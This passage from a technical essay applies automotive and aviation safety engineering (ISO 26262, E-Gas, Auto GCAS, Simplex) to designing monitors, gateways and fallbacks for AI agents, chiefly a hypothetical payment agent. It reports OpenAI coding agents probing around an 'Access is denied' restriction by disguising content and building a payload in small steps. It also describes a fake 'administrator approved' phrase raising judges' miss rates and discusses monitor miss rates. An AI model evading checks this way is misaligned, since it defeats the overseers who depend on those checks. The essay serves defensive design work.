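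In the example, level 2 cuts the torque after the third comparison, and the driver sees a warning light. If the processor itself is faulty, level 2's comparison may be wrong too. The separate chip then receives a wrong answer, or none, and cuts the power.

E-Gas permits stopping the engine only when no other reaction keeps the car controllable. A car that loses power in fast traffic can be hit from behind, and Becker and colleagues give this hazard the same top rating as unwanted acceleration. Their seven example safe states include a slower response to the pedal, a limit on speed, and zero torque for when the milder states do not work. *Method and device for monitoring and controlling a vehicle engine*, a patent for processors with several cores, adds a backup module that keeps the engine's main functions running. The backup module has a monitor too, a sensible precaution for any fallback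 that continues to act.

### How cars get their integrity levels

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the most demanding. A rating of QM (quality management) is below A and means that ordinary good development practice is enough. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The standard gives the resulting level in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

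Becker and colleagues apply this to unwanted acceleration at high speed in heavy traffic. The injuries can be fatal (3), drivers are often in such traffic (4), and a rear-wheel-drive car is hard to control (3), so the sum is 10 and the rating is D. They consider a front-wheel-drive car easier to control (2), which would give C, but the worst case determines the rating. A feature that works only when the car is stationary, such as one that stops it rolling back on a hill, needs only ASIL B for the same hazard because a crash would happen at low speed. An agent's owner can likewise restrict the agent to actions with limited consequences before building a stronger monitor.

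The three inputs to an ASIL describe the harm and the circumstances, not the failure rate of the control program. The chemical plant's method, by contrast, needs a demand rate, which for an agent is largely a guess. Assigning an ASIL still takes judgement. Analysts disagreed on the ratings for two of the seven hazards in the study, and no public statistics on controllability were available to settle the matter. An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers have to develop and test a function, but it does not translate into a permitted miss rate. For ASIL D, the standard adds a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures an hour, but it sets no failure rate for software.

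### Giving the monitor the whole rating

Developing an entire engine control program to ASIL D would be expensive. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between redundant elements with lower ratings, which it calls decomposition. Microchip's *System Design Approach* gives the reason: a complex system is unlikely to consist only of parts that fail safely by nature, so its designers combine subsystems with lower ratings to reach the required level. The permitted pairs are:

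| Original rating | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, each pair adds up to the original rating. This is only a memory aid, since the levels are not probabilities.

The pair of D and QM is the most useful for AI agents. The monitor must meet ASIL D, while the complex function needs no safety rating. Nobody knows how to develop a language model to ASIL D, but this rule makes that unnecessary if the monitor and the gateway can stop every harmful action on their own.

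Decomposition is valid only if the two elements are independent, meaning that no failure can spread from one to the other and no shared cause can disable both. In their requirements for the torque controller, Becker and colleagues apply the higher rating to all the elements if engineers cannot demonstrate independence. An engine program that can corrupt its monitor would then have to meet ASIL D itself. They also require that a failure in one redundant part's power supply or communication path does not affect the other's.

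The second part of *E-gas Monitoring Concept* adds the condition that levels 1 and 2 be developed independently, so that a design error does not affect both in the same way. A monitor built from the same language model as the agent would have difficulty meeting this condition.

Engineers disagree about which Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) the E-Gas design is suitable for. *EGAS Architecture Concept* recommends it for ASIL B and below and prefers two processing units for ASIL C and D. Becker and colleagues list three-level monitoring among the safeguards against unwanted acceleration, a hazard they rate ASIL D.

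### Freedom from interference for an agent

Freedom from interference is the part of independence that concerns spreading failures. Under ISO 26262, engineers examine three ways one program can disturb another, and each has a counterpart in an agent deployment.

| Interference | In an engine controller | Requirement for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Level 1 overwrites a limit that level 2 uses | The agent cannot change the monitor's rules, credentials, logs or software |
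| Timing | Level 1 takes so much processor time that level 2 runs late | The monitor has its own computing capacity, and the gateway refuses a payment if no verdict arrives in time |
| Communication | A message arrives corrupted, late, twice or from the wrong sender | Each verdict names one payment, its amount and its account, expires soon and works only once |

These requirements help only if the gateway alone holds the bank credentials, so that every payment has to pass through it. The monitor should also look up the supplier's account in the company's register instead of relying on the number the agent provides, just as level 2 reads the pedal through its own signal.

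The gateway should also require a heartbeat, a short signal that the monitor sends every second or so. If the monitor fails, payments that each need its verdict stop anyway. The loss of the heartbeat must also stop small payments that the agent has standing permission to make and any batch already on its way.

Because a monitor can send a heartbeat while giving wrong verdicts, the owner also needs a counterpart to level 3. A small program without a language model could run the proof tests, choosing at random between a harmful payment and a harmless one for each test. A monitor that always gives the same verdict would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten such tests. If the answers are wrong or late, the program revokes the gateway's bank credentials, much as engine control cuts power to the throttle. The test cases should be clear, and the program should confirm a failure with a second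 round, so that an occasional misjudgement does not stop all payments. Each morning, the program should also revoke the credentials, check that a dummy payment fails, and restore them, just as engine control tests its shut-off path in every driving cycle.

An agent can test these barriers harder than an engine program does. A faulty torque calculation may overwrite a limit by accident, but an agent can keep trying different routes until it finds a way past, as OpenAI has seen its own agents do.

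### OpenAI's internal monitoring and the time available

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the end of a session and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

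In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps that each looked harmless, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI's internal agents can also read the safeguards' documentation and code and, in some cases, try to change the safeguards. By the standard of ISO 26262, OpenAI would have to show that such attempts cannot succeed before treating the agent and the safeguards as independent.

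The fault-tolerant time interval shows which harms this kind of review can prevent. An action taken ten minutes into a two-hour session may go unreviewed for 140 minutes, and a person then has to respond. The table applies this delay to four harms, using illustrative times.

| Harm | Time before it is permanent | What a review after the session can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes confidential data | Seconds to minutes | Limit further copying, but not undo the disclosure |
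| The agent deletes files that have a 30-day backup | 30 days | Prevent permanent loss |
| The agent writes a hidden flaw into code that awaits approval | Until the code goes into use | Prevent the harm if the alert comes first |
| The agent switches off a safeguard | Until the next harmful action | Prevent only what happens after someone restores it |

Late review also has advantages. A monitor that reads the whole session can detect a payload built in small steps, which a check on each action might miss. It can also find a systematic failure early enough to prevent many repetitions. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the agent to work around the restriction, and revising it made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

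For the payment agent, the result depends on when the bank acts. Suppose the bank executes all orders at 5 p.m. and the agent works in eight one-hour sessions from 9 a.m. Suppose also that the monitor needs 30 minutes after each session and a clerk needs another hour to withdraw an order. The clerk can withdraw a payment from the session that ends at 3 p.m. by 4.30, but would not finish until 5.30 for the session that ends at 4 p.m., so the last two sessions have no protection. Even a monitor that recognised every harmful payment would have a PFD of 0.25, which is worse than the limit for SIL 1, and would let five of the 20 through each year. If the bank executed payments instantly, the monitor would prevent no harmful payments.

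Gaps in coverage also add to the PFD. OpenAI reports that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, falls outside its monitoring. If the payment agent had a gap of 0.1% and harmful payments were spread evenly across its traffic, the gap would add 0.001 to the PFD. This is twice the budget of 0.0005 for a monitoring layer working alone, but a fiftieth of the 0.05 allowed alongside the independent layer that stops 99%. Assuming an even spread is optimistic, because an agent looking for a way around a restriction may end up in setups that the monitor does not cover.

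OpenAI cannot yet reliably measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported through other channels, but employees report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that it catches well-hidden misbehaviour. It also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI says faster review could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect. This would remove the delay, but the miss rate would still be unknown.

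### Torque has a limit that software can compute

Level 2 can be simple because a few measurements determine how much torque is acceptable. This remains largely true even in a hybrid car with two motors. In Juenemann and Niemann's *Monitoring system for a hybrid drive* (2011), the monitor adds the actual torque of the electric motor to that of the combustion engine and compares the sum with a permissible total. Even a simple Level 2 takes effort, though. Becker and colleagues derived 202 safety requirements for accelerator control in electric cars, and Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm (2018) derived 204 for diesel cars in a companion study with the same title, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*.

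As the engine program takes on more functions, the limit becomes less precise. In Bederna's example, the program learns the pedal's end positions, so level 2 has to tolerate the largest correction the program might make, and the wider tolerance lets more faults through. Bederna's alternative is to run parts of the level 1 program on test data and compare the results bit by bit with stored answers. This finds hardware faults, but developers have to find software errors through reviews and simulations. The test would catch few of an agent's harmful actions, which mostly come from its training and inputs and can occur on a computer that works perfectly.

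Some limits on an agent are as easy to compute as torque. A short program can check whether an account is in the register, whether an invoice number has already appeared and whether the amount exceeds the order. It cannot check whether a supplier did the work on the invoice, or whether "settle the outstanding invoices" was meant to include one that the company disputes. OpenAI uses a large language model to assess whether an agent's behaviour fits the user's intent. Pairing a D-rated monitor with a QM-rated agent then loses its main advantage, because the monitor is about as hard to develop to a high rating as the agent.

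The owner can keep part of that advantage by splitting the monitor. Fixed rules in the gateway enforce the limits a program can compute, and engineers can develop and test these rules to a high standard. A language model judges the remaining cases, and the owner assumes a miss rate no lower than tests support. If the rules stopped 15 of the 20 harmful payments a year without fail, the language model would have to judge the other five. To keep executed harmful payments within 0.01 a year, it could miss at most 0.01 / 5 = 0.002 of them, or one in 500.

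## How an F-16 decides when to take control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, leaves the pilot in control until the last moment at which an automatic pull-up can still clear the terrain. It intervenes this late because fighter pilots often have good reason to dive towards the ground. An engine controller, by contrast, can cut the torque as soon as it confirms a fault, because no driver needs more torque than the pedal requests.

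In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

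### Finding the last moment

*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of slides by Skoog from the test programme NASA ran with the Air Force, describes the calculation. The computer reads terrain heights from a stored digital map. It collects the map points in an area ahead of the aircraft, sorts them by distance and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This gives a simple profile of the worst terrain the aircraft could meet.

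The computer then predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. It assumes a short delay, then a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and finally a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight and available thrust, and both the path and the terrain profile include an allowance for error. The system starts the recovery when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain profile, so the aircraft may dive straight toward a mountain for some time before the system acts.

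Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the pilot can also override it.

Skoog's team measured the safety margin as available reaction time, which is how long the recovery could be delayed before it was too late. Time is a better measure than height because 500 feet may be ample in a shallow descent but too little in a steep dive. Test crews began with a margin of at least four seconds and worked down to no less than 1.5.

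### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot's mission, and only then to prevent collisions. Earlier systems had shown the need for this order. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) names excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation at the time, because pilots quickly learned to tune them out. Light aircraft have the same problem. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that operators often ignore or disable warning systems that are prone to false alarms. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) describes the problem as still neglected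 in research.

The system avoids false alarms mainly by waiting until the last moment, which gives the pilot every chance to pull up first. A stronger automatic pull-up allows a longer wait, so a more capable fallback also reduces false alarms. The Air Force tested this on low-level flights. On the final flight, the system never activated unnecessarily, even though an engineer on board saw dirt flying up from the desert floor, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

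"Do no harm" comes first because a system that can take over the controls can also cause a crash. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. They distinguish crashes the system was not designed to prevent, crashes it tries but fails to prevent, and crashes it causes. The system's risk ratio is the total of all three divided by the number of crashes expected without the system. A ratio above one means the system makes flying more dangerous.

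For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose allowing a failed rescue at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An activation that creates a new risk of collision may occur at most once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route. These limits are stricter because such an activation adds a danger, whereas a failed rescue leaves the pilot in one that already existed. The proposed limits are not FAA policy.

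### The record

Shapiro reports that the test aircraft made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If those were independent trials, the chance of failure per pull-up would be below 3 / 1,670 = 0.0018 with 95% confidence, an upper bound in the SIL 2 band. Testers chose the conditions, so the figure does not cover situations they left out.

AFRL, the laboratory that developed the system, gives a broader estimate in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, where it says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground crashes. The remaining 2% would correspond to a PFD of 0.02, which is about eleven times the limit from the tests and only in the SIL 1 band. Most of the remaining risk may therefore come from situations where the system does not or cannot act, rather than from pull-ups that fail.

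The Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s by April 2022, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). However, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three F-22 cases as a definite save. A count of saves is not enough to calculate a PFD, which also requires the number of times the system was needed and failed.

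### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism supervises an unverified controller. In the best-known form, the Simplex architecture, an untrusted advanced controller normally runs the system, a trusted baseline controller can keep it safe, and a decision module chooses between them. On the F-16, the pilot is the untrusted controller. In an agent deployment, the agent is the untrusted controller, the fallback is the baseline controller, and the monitor with its switching logic is the decision module.

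The decision module has to check whether the system can still recover, not just whether it is safe at the moment. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The module also has to allow for its own delay.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a wall. The trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The decision module checks every 0.3 seconds, and switching takes another 0.2. The untrusted controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the switch is complete. If the module waits for one more check before it switches, the car may be travelling at 21 metres per second with 39.75 metres left, and it would need 44.1 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch now, even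 though the car would stop ten metres from the wall if it braked immediately.

For the general rule, let R be the set of states from which the fallback, once in control, prevents the harm for good. Let T be the time between decisions and D the time a switch takes. The switching condition is:

**Leave the agent in control at time t only if every state it could reach up to time t + T + D is in R.**

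The proof that this keeps the system safe takes four steps:

1. The agent receives control only when the condition holds, so the system begins in R.
2. After a successful check at time t, the system stays in R until t + T + D, whatever the agent does. No state in R is itself harmful, since the fallback could not prevent a harm that had already happened.
3. At t + T the monitor checks again. If the condition holds, step 2 applies again from that time.
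4. If it does not hold, the monitor orders a switch, and the fallback takes over by t + T + D. The system is still in R at that point, so the fallback prevents the harm from then on.

The agent can be arbitrarily bad, because the proof never uses anything about its quality. An owner can even replace the model without repeating the proof, provided that the new one cannot do more between two checks than the old one could. The proof does rest on other assumptions, and each can fail in a deployment:

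| Assumption | How it could fail for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| The monitor knows the true state | The supplier register contains a forged account |
| The monitor considers everything that can happen before the switch | The agent starts a batch job that the monitor does not know about |
| The fallback works from every state in R | The clerk's permission to withdraw payments has expired |
| Checks and switches happen on time | The monitor is overloaded and answers late |
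| The definition of harm is complete | Nobody listed the disclosure of bank details as a harm |

*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, gives a similar proof, checked by a theorem prover, that a Simplex system is safe if it meets three conditions. First, the system must start in a safe state that either satisfies the monitor's condition or is one the fallback can handle. Second, every run of the untrusted controller between checks must stay safe and, if it breaks the monitor's condition, must end in a state the fallback can handle. Third, from any state it can handle, the fallback must keep the system safe for as long as it runs.

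The framework was also applied to a braking car whose untrusted controller is a black box with limited acceleration. Trying to prove the car safe showed how short the time between checks had to be. Even with the proof, the designer has to show that a real system meets the three conditions.

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for this approach, covers methods for using runtime assurance to keep complex aircraft functions within safe bounds. NASA designed a collision-avoidance framework with this standard in mind, and LeClair and colleagues report on 61.3 hours of flight tests of the framework in a light aircraft. The system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in its software, so the parts evidently still need testing even when the architecture is sound.

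### When nobody can verify the fallback

Classic Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, and that proof is difficult for complicated systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues) replaces the proof with a check during operation.

At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and a second untrusted controller adds a plan for what to do afterwards. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence would keep the system safe permanently, the module executes the first command and stores the rest. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command from the last plan it accepted, so the system always has a checked plan to follow.

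Black-Box Simplex keeps the system safe as long as its module never accepts an unsafe plan and a safe plan exists at the start. A module that rejects everything would meet the first requirement, so a second proof shows that a good controller keeps control. This proof assumes that all the controller's commands are recoverable, that the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the module accepts every safe plan. In a simulation with 15 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks flew them directly, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,500 feet apart. The method requires additional computing time and an accurate model of the system.

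An agent's owner could use the same idea by requiring an undo script with each risky action. The agent could write the script itself, because the monitor would test the script by running the action and then the script on a copy of the data and comparing the result with the original. This works for a database or a folder of files, but not for a payment, because the company cannot make a test copy of the bank and the forger.

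### Which actions an agent can take back

For an agent, the state includes at least files, money, messages and permissions. An action leaves the system recoverable only if someone has tested a way to undo it, so a backup that nobody has restored should not count.

| Part of the state | Action | Undo | Latest time for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Edit a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Before anyone or anything uses the new version |
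| Money | Release a payment | None that the company controls | Before release |
| Messages | Email a customer | None | Before sending |
| Permissions | Give a colleague access to a folder | Withdraw the access | Before the colleague opens the folder |

The last column shows the latest point at which a monitor can step in, like the last moment at which the F-16 can take control. A monitor can use the time until then to gather evidence, which should reduce false blocks. That time depends on the surroundings as well as the action. If the payment software reloads its settings every minute, an edit to the settings file is recoverable for less than a minute, even with perfect version control.

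A queued payment shows how to apply the condition. Suppose again that the bank executes all orders at 5 p.m. and a clerk needs an hour to withdraw one, but that the monitor now decides every 30 minutes. At 3.30 p.m. it can leave an unresolved payment in the queue, because a withdrawal ordered at 4 p.m. would finish just in time. At 4 p.m. it must order the withdrawal of any payment it has not cleared, because a withdrawal ordered at 4.30 p.m. would finish at 5.30 p.m.

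The proof helps much less with the decision to clear a payment. Once the bank has executed a forged payment, no fallback can prevent the harm, so the condition holds only if the monitor correctly recognises the payment as genuine. The monitor's miss rate therefore limits the guarantee for irreversible actions. Simplex helps owners more if they make actions reversible, for example with a longer queue, than if they apply it to irreversible ones.

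### Two reversible steps that cannot be reversed together

Suppose the supplier register has one backup. The agent is asked to free up storage, so it replaces the register with a shortened version and then deletes the backup. Each action has a tested undo. Staff can restore the register from the backup, or make a new backup from the register.

| Actions taken | Full register | Backup | Recoverable? |
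|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shorten the register | No | Yes | Yes, from the backup |
| Delete the backup | Yes | No | Yes, from the register |
| Both | No | No | No |

A monitor that looks up each type of action in a list would allow both actions, because both are marked "reversible". The switching condition blocks whichever action comes second, because it would lead to the bottom row. The list that Bhadane and colleagues have operators keep needs this addition, because whether an action is reversible depends on what has happened before.

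The same loss can occur if two agents act at once. One asks to shorten the register and the other to delete the backup, and the monitor checks both requests against the top row. The gateway must therefore finish or cancel one action before it checks another that affects the same data. Similarly, if the agent removes the fallback's right to restore the register, every action that relied on that right becomes irreversible, even though no data has changed.

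Work on vehicles has begun to address such consequences. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters check local safety, such as whether a manoeuvre leads to a collision. Its method also checks whether a command leaves enough of the budget to complete the mission. A monitor for agents could likewise reserve the storage, time and permissions that the fallback would need.

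### What a gate can enforce

In the theoretical paper *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (July 2026) examines which policies a gate can enforce on an agent that uses tools. The gate receives each proposed action and the history of completed ones, and decides on the action before it takes effect. Ray proves that the gate can enforce a policy without disturbing compliant behaviour if and only if every violation happens at an identifiable action and the gate has enough memory to recognise that action.

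A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets this test because any breach occurs at a specific transfer. A rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws its access also meets it. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails because the gate must allow or block a payment before the confirmation could arrive, and it cannot stop the payment afterwards. The owner could replace it with an enforceable rule, such as "make no further payment to a supplier who has not confirmed the last one".

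The theory also shows that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine in advance whether those rules would ever forbid anything. A program can always determine this for a narrower language whose counters only go up. That language still covers spending limits and withdrawn access, so an owner loses little by using it.

These results assume that the gate has correct facts and that blocking an action has no effect of its own. Ray separately considers a gate that relies on a fallible judge, such as a language model. At each miss rate, the available information limits how low the rate of false blocks can be, and combining rules that use the same information cannot lower that limit. A calibration procedure can keep the average miss rate below a target if the harmful actions it uses resemble those in operation.

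Calibrating judges to a low miss rate can make them block most harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions. For a target miss rate of 5%, the calibration procedure set every judge to block everything. For 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. An attacker can also break the assumption behind the calibration. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rates of eight of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold.

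Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In 949 test runs, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to four, but it blocked 78% of calls and cut task success from 25% to 18%. Ray then compared 389 tasks with and without a gate. In the strict gate comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. For a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Because some attacks succeeded only with a gate, an owner cannot calculate a monitor's effect from recordings of an agent that ran without one.

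### Estimating the probability of staying safe

ProbGuard is a monitor that tries to predict trouble several steps ahead (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove is harmless, and so is leaving the kitchen to fetch a parcel, but leaving while the stove is on becomes more dangerous the longer the robot is away.

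The developers choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state. They record the agent at work and count how often it moves from one state to another. In this example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, a probability of about 17%. From these probabilities, ProbGuard calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that chance is below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

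The threshold and the response strongly affected the results in simulated household tasks:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below a 50% chance of staying safe | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping it did at the same threshold. In driving simulations, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%. At 50% it flagged three quarters of the safe runs, and at 70% it flagged all of them.

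With enough recordings, ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee that its estimate is probably close to the true value. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires between 185 and 1,016 recordings for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. The developers used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the results above. Even with enough recordings, an error of 0.1 would be 200 times the payment agent's budget of 0.0005.

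The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot behaves differently after an interruption and no state records interruptions, more data will not correct the estimate. A new model would also need new recordings, because the probabilities describe the old model's behaviour. Simplex avoids this dependence by checking whether the fallback can still rescue the system, rather than estimating how likely the agent is to need it. ProbGuard is therefore more useful as an early warning than as proof that the agent can safely continue.

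### When the fallback does the damage

Stopping, the obvious fallback for software, is not always safe. Suppose an agent is converting the amounts on 10,000 unpaid invoices from dollars to cents, and the monitor stops it after 6,000. A payment program that expects dollars would pay $50,000 on a converted $500 invoice, and one that expects cents would pay $5 on an unconverted $500 invoice. The data was usable before the conversion and would have been usable after it, but neither program can read all of it correctly partway through.

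Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can use a standstill as its safe state, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, may need a circle it can fly repeatedly. They also stress that the set of safe states depends on the controller. The half-finished migration is unrecoverable if the fallback can only stop, but recoverable if it can also restore the original amounts.

Many databases can treat a group of changes as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the monitor stops the agent during a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. If a migration is too large for one transaction, the agent can convert a copy of the data while the payment program keeps using the original. The gateway can then switch to the copy after a check. If neither method is possible, the fallback should hold all payments before it stops the migration. In each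 case, the owner needs to test the fallback by interrupting a trial migration at several points, including during the fallback.

LeClair and colleagues suggest suppressing Auto GCAS activations during take-off and landing, when an unnecessary manoeuvre would be most dangerous. An owner could similarly forbid the monitor to interrupt the final switch to the converted data, but would then have to check the whole step in advance. LeClair and colleagues also rely on an independent autopilot that carries out only normal manoeuvres, whatever Auto GCAS commands. An owner could limit a payment fallback in a similar way by giving it credentials that let it hold payments and restore records but never send money.

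Even holding a payment can cause harm, for instance if a supplier stops delivering a vital part. Suppose the payment agent's monitoring layer lets through 0.01 harmful payments a year and produces 800 false blocks, and one false block in 1,000 is as damaging as a forged payment. The risk ratio would be (0.01 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.04, so the company would be far better off with the layer. But the false blocks would cause 80 times as much harm as the harmful payments it let through. To keep the harm from false blocks within 0.01 cases a year as well, at most one in 80,000 could be that damaging.

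## How the Codex coding agent stops, retries and hands over to a person

Auto GCAS flies one recovery manoeuvre and then gives the controls back to the pilot. A coding agent usually tries something else when a monitor blocks its action, so its switching logic also needs rules for how many attempts to allow and when to call a person. OpenAI has published such rules for its Codex agent in enough detail that readers can look for gaps.

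In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second agent reviews the main agent's requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer sees the recent conversation, tool results and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. Codex brings in a person if the main agent finds no acceptable alternative or is denied too many times.

The reviewer rates each request by risk. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer denies all critical-risk actions and approves a high-risk action only if the user has clearly authorised it and no rule forbids it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where the policy allows them.

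### Where 10,000 actions go

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Sent to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
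| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three. The snapshot does not show how many of the seven denied actions were harmful. OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that its staff had approved in March 2026, and the reviewer denied 0.9% of them. That rate would produce six or seven denials in 720 harmless requests, so all seven denials could be mistakes. Some of the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 unreviewed ones could have been harmful.

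OpenAI used test cases to measure how often the reviewer misses harmful actions, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer catches.

| Test | Contents | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection | Synthetic attacks through hostile text, aimed at running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
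| MonitoringBench, hard version | Whole sequences of actions, which count as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in them | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The prompt-injection result leaves out destructive deletions and data tampering, and recall falls to 90.2% when they are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it did not rate them as serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with that rating. Some of the misses may reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful. A long sequence gives the reviewer several chances to object, so the MonitoringBench figure is not a rate per action.

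These rates apply to coding, but they give the payment agent's owner a sense of scale. With the independent layer that stops 99% of harmful payments, the monitoring layer is allowed to fail on at most 0.05 of demands, and a miss rate of 0.097 is almost twice that. Without the independent layer, the limit is 0.0005, and even the best result, 0.007, is 14 times that.

OpenAI says Auto-review is not a security guarantee and that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands in the company's own testing. It also warns against relying on the reviewer to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model may act entirely inside the sandbox or make requests that look harmless.

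### The rules as a state machine

The table arranges the rules OpenAI documented in May 2026 as a state machine, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The action stays inside the sandbox | Running; the action runs |
| Running | The action needs approval to cross the boundary | Under review; the action waits |
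| Under review | The reviewer approves | Running; the action runs |
| Under review | The reviewer denies | Denied |
| Under review | No answer arrives in time | Timed out |
| Denied | The agent finds a safer alternative | Running |
| Denied | The agent asks the user, or reaches a limit on denials | Stopped |
| Timed out | The agent learns that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe | Running; the action has not run |
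| Denied or stopped | The user approves one retry | Overridden |
| Overridden | The agent retries the exact action | Under review |
| Stopped | The user gives a new instruction | Running |

After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. Codex interrupts the turn (its work on one user message) after three consecutive denials or ten denials in the last 50 reviews of that turn. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials.

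A user can override a denial by approving one recently denied action. When the agent retries that action, the reviewer receives the approval but can still deny the action if the policy does not let users permit that kind of action.

The limits on denials catch an agent that is stuck in a loop. For example, an agent that is denied once in every five reviews reaches ten denials at the 46th review. If it is denied once in every six, it never has more than nine denials in the last 50 reviews, so it can continue. To detect a persistent low rate of harmful requests, an owner also needs a count over a longer period.

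### Checking every path

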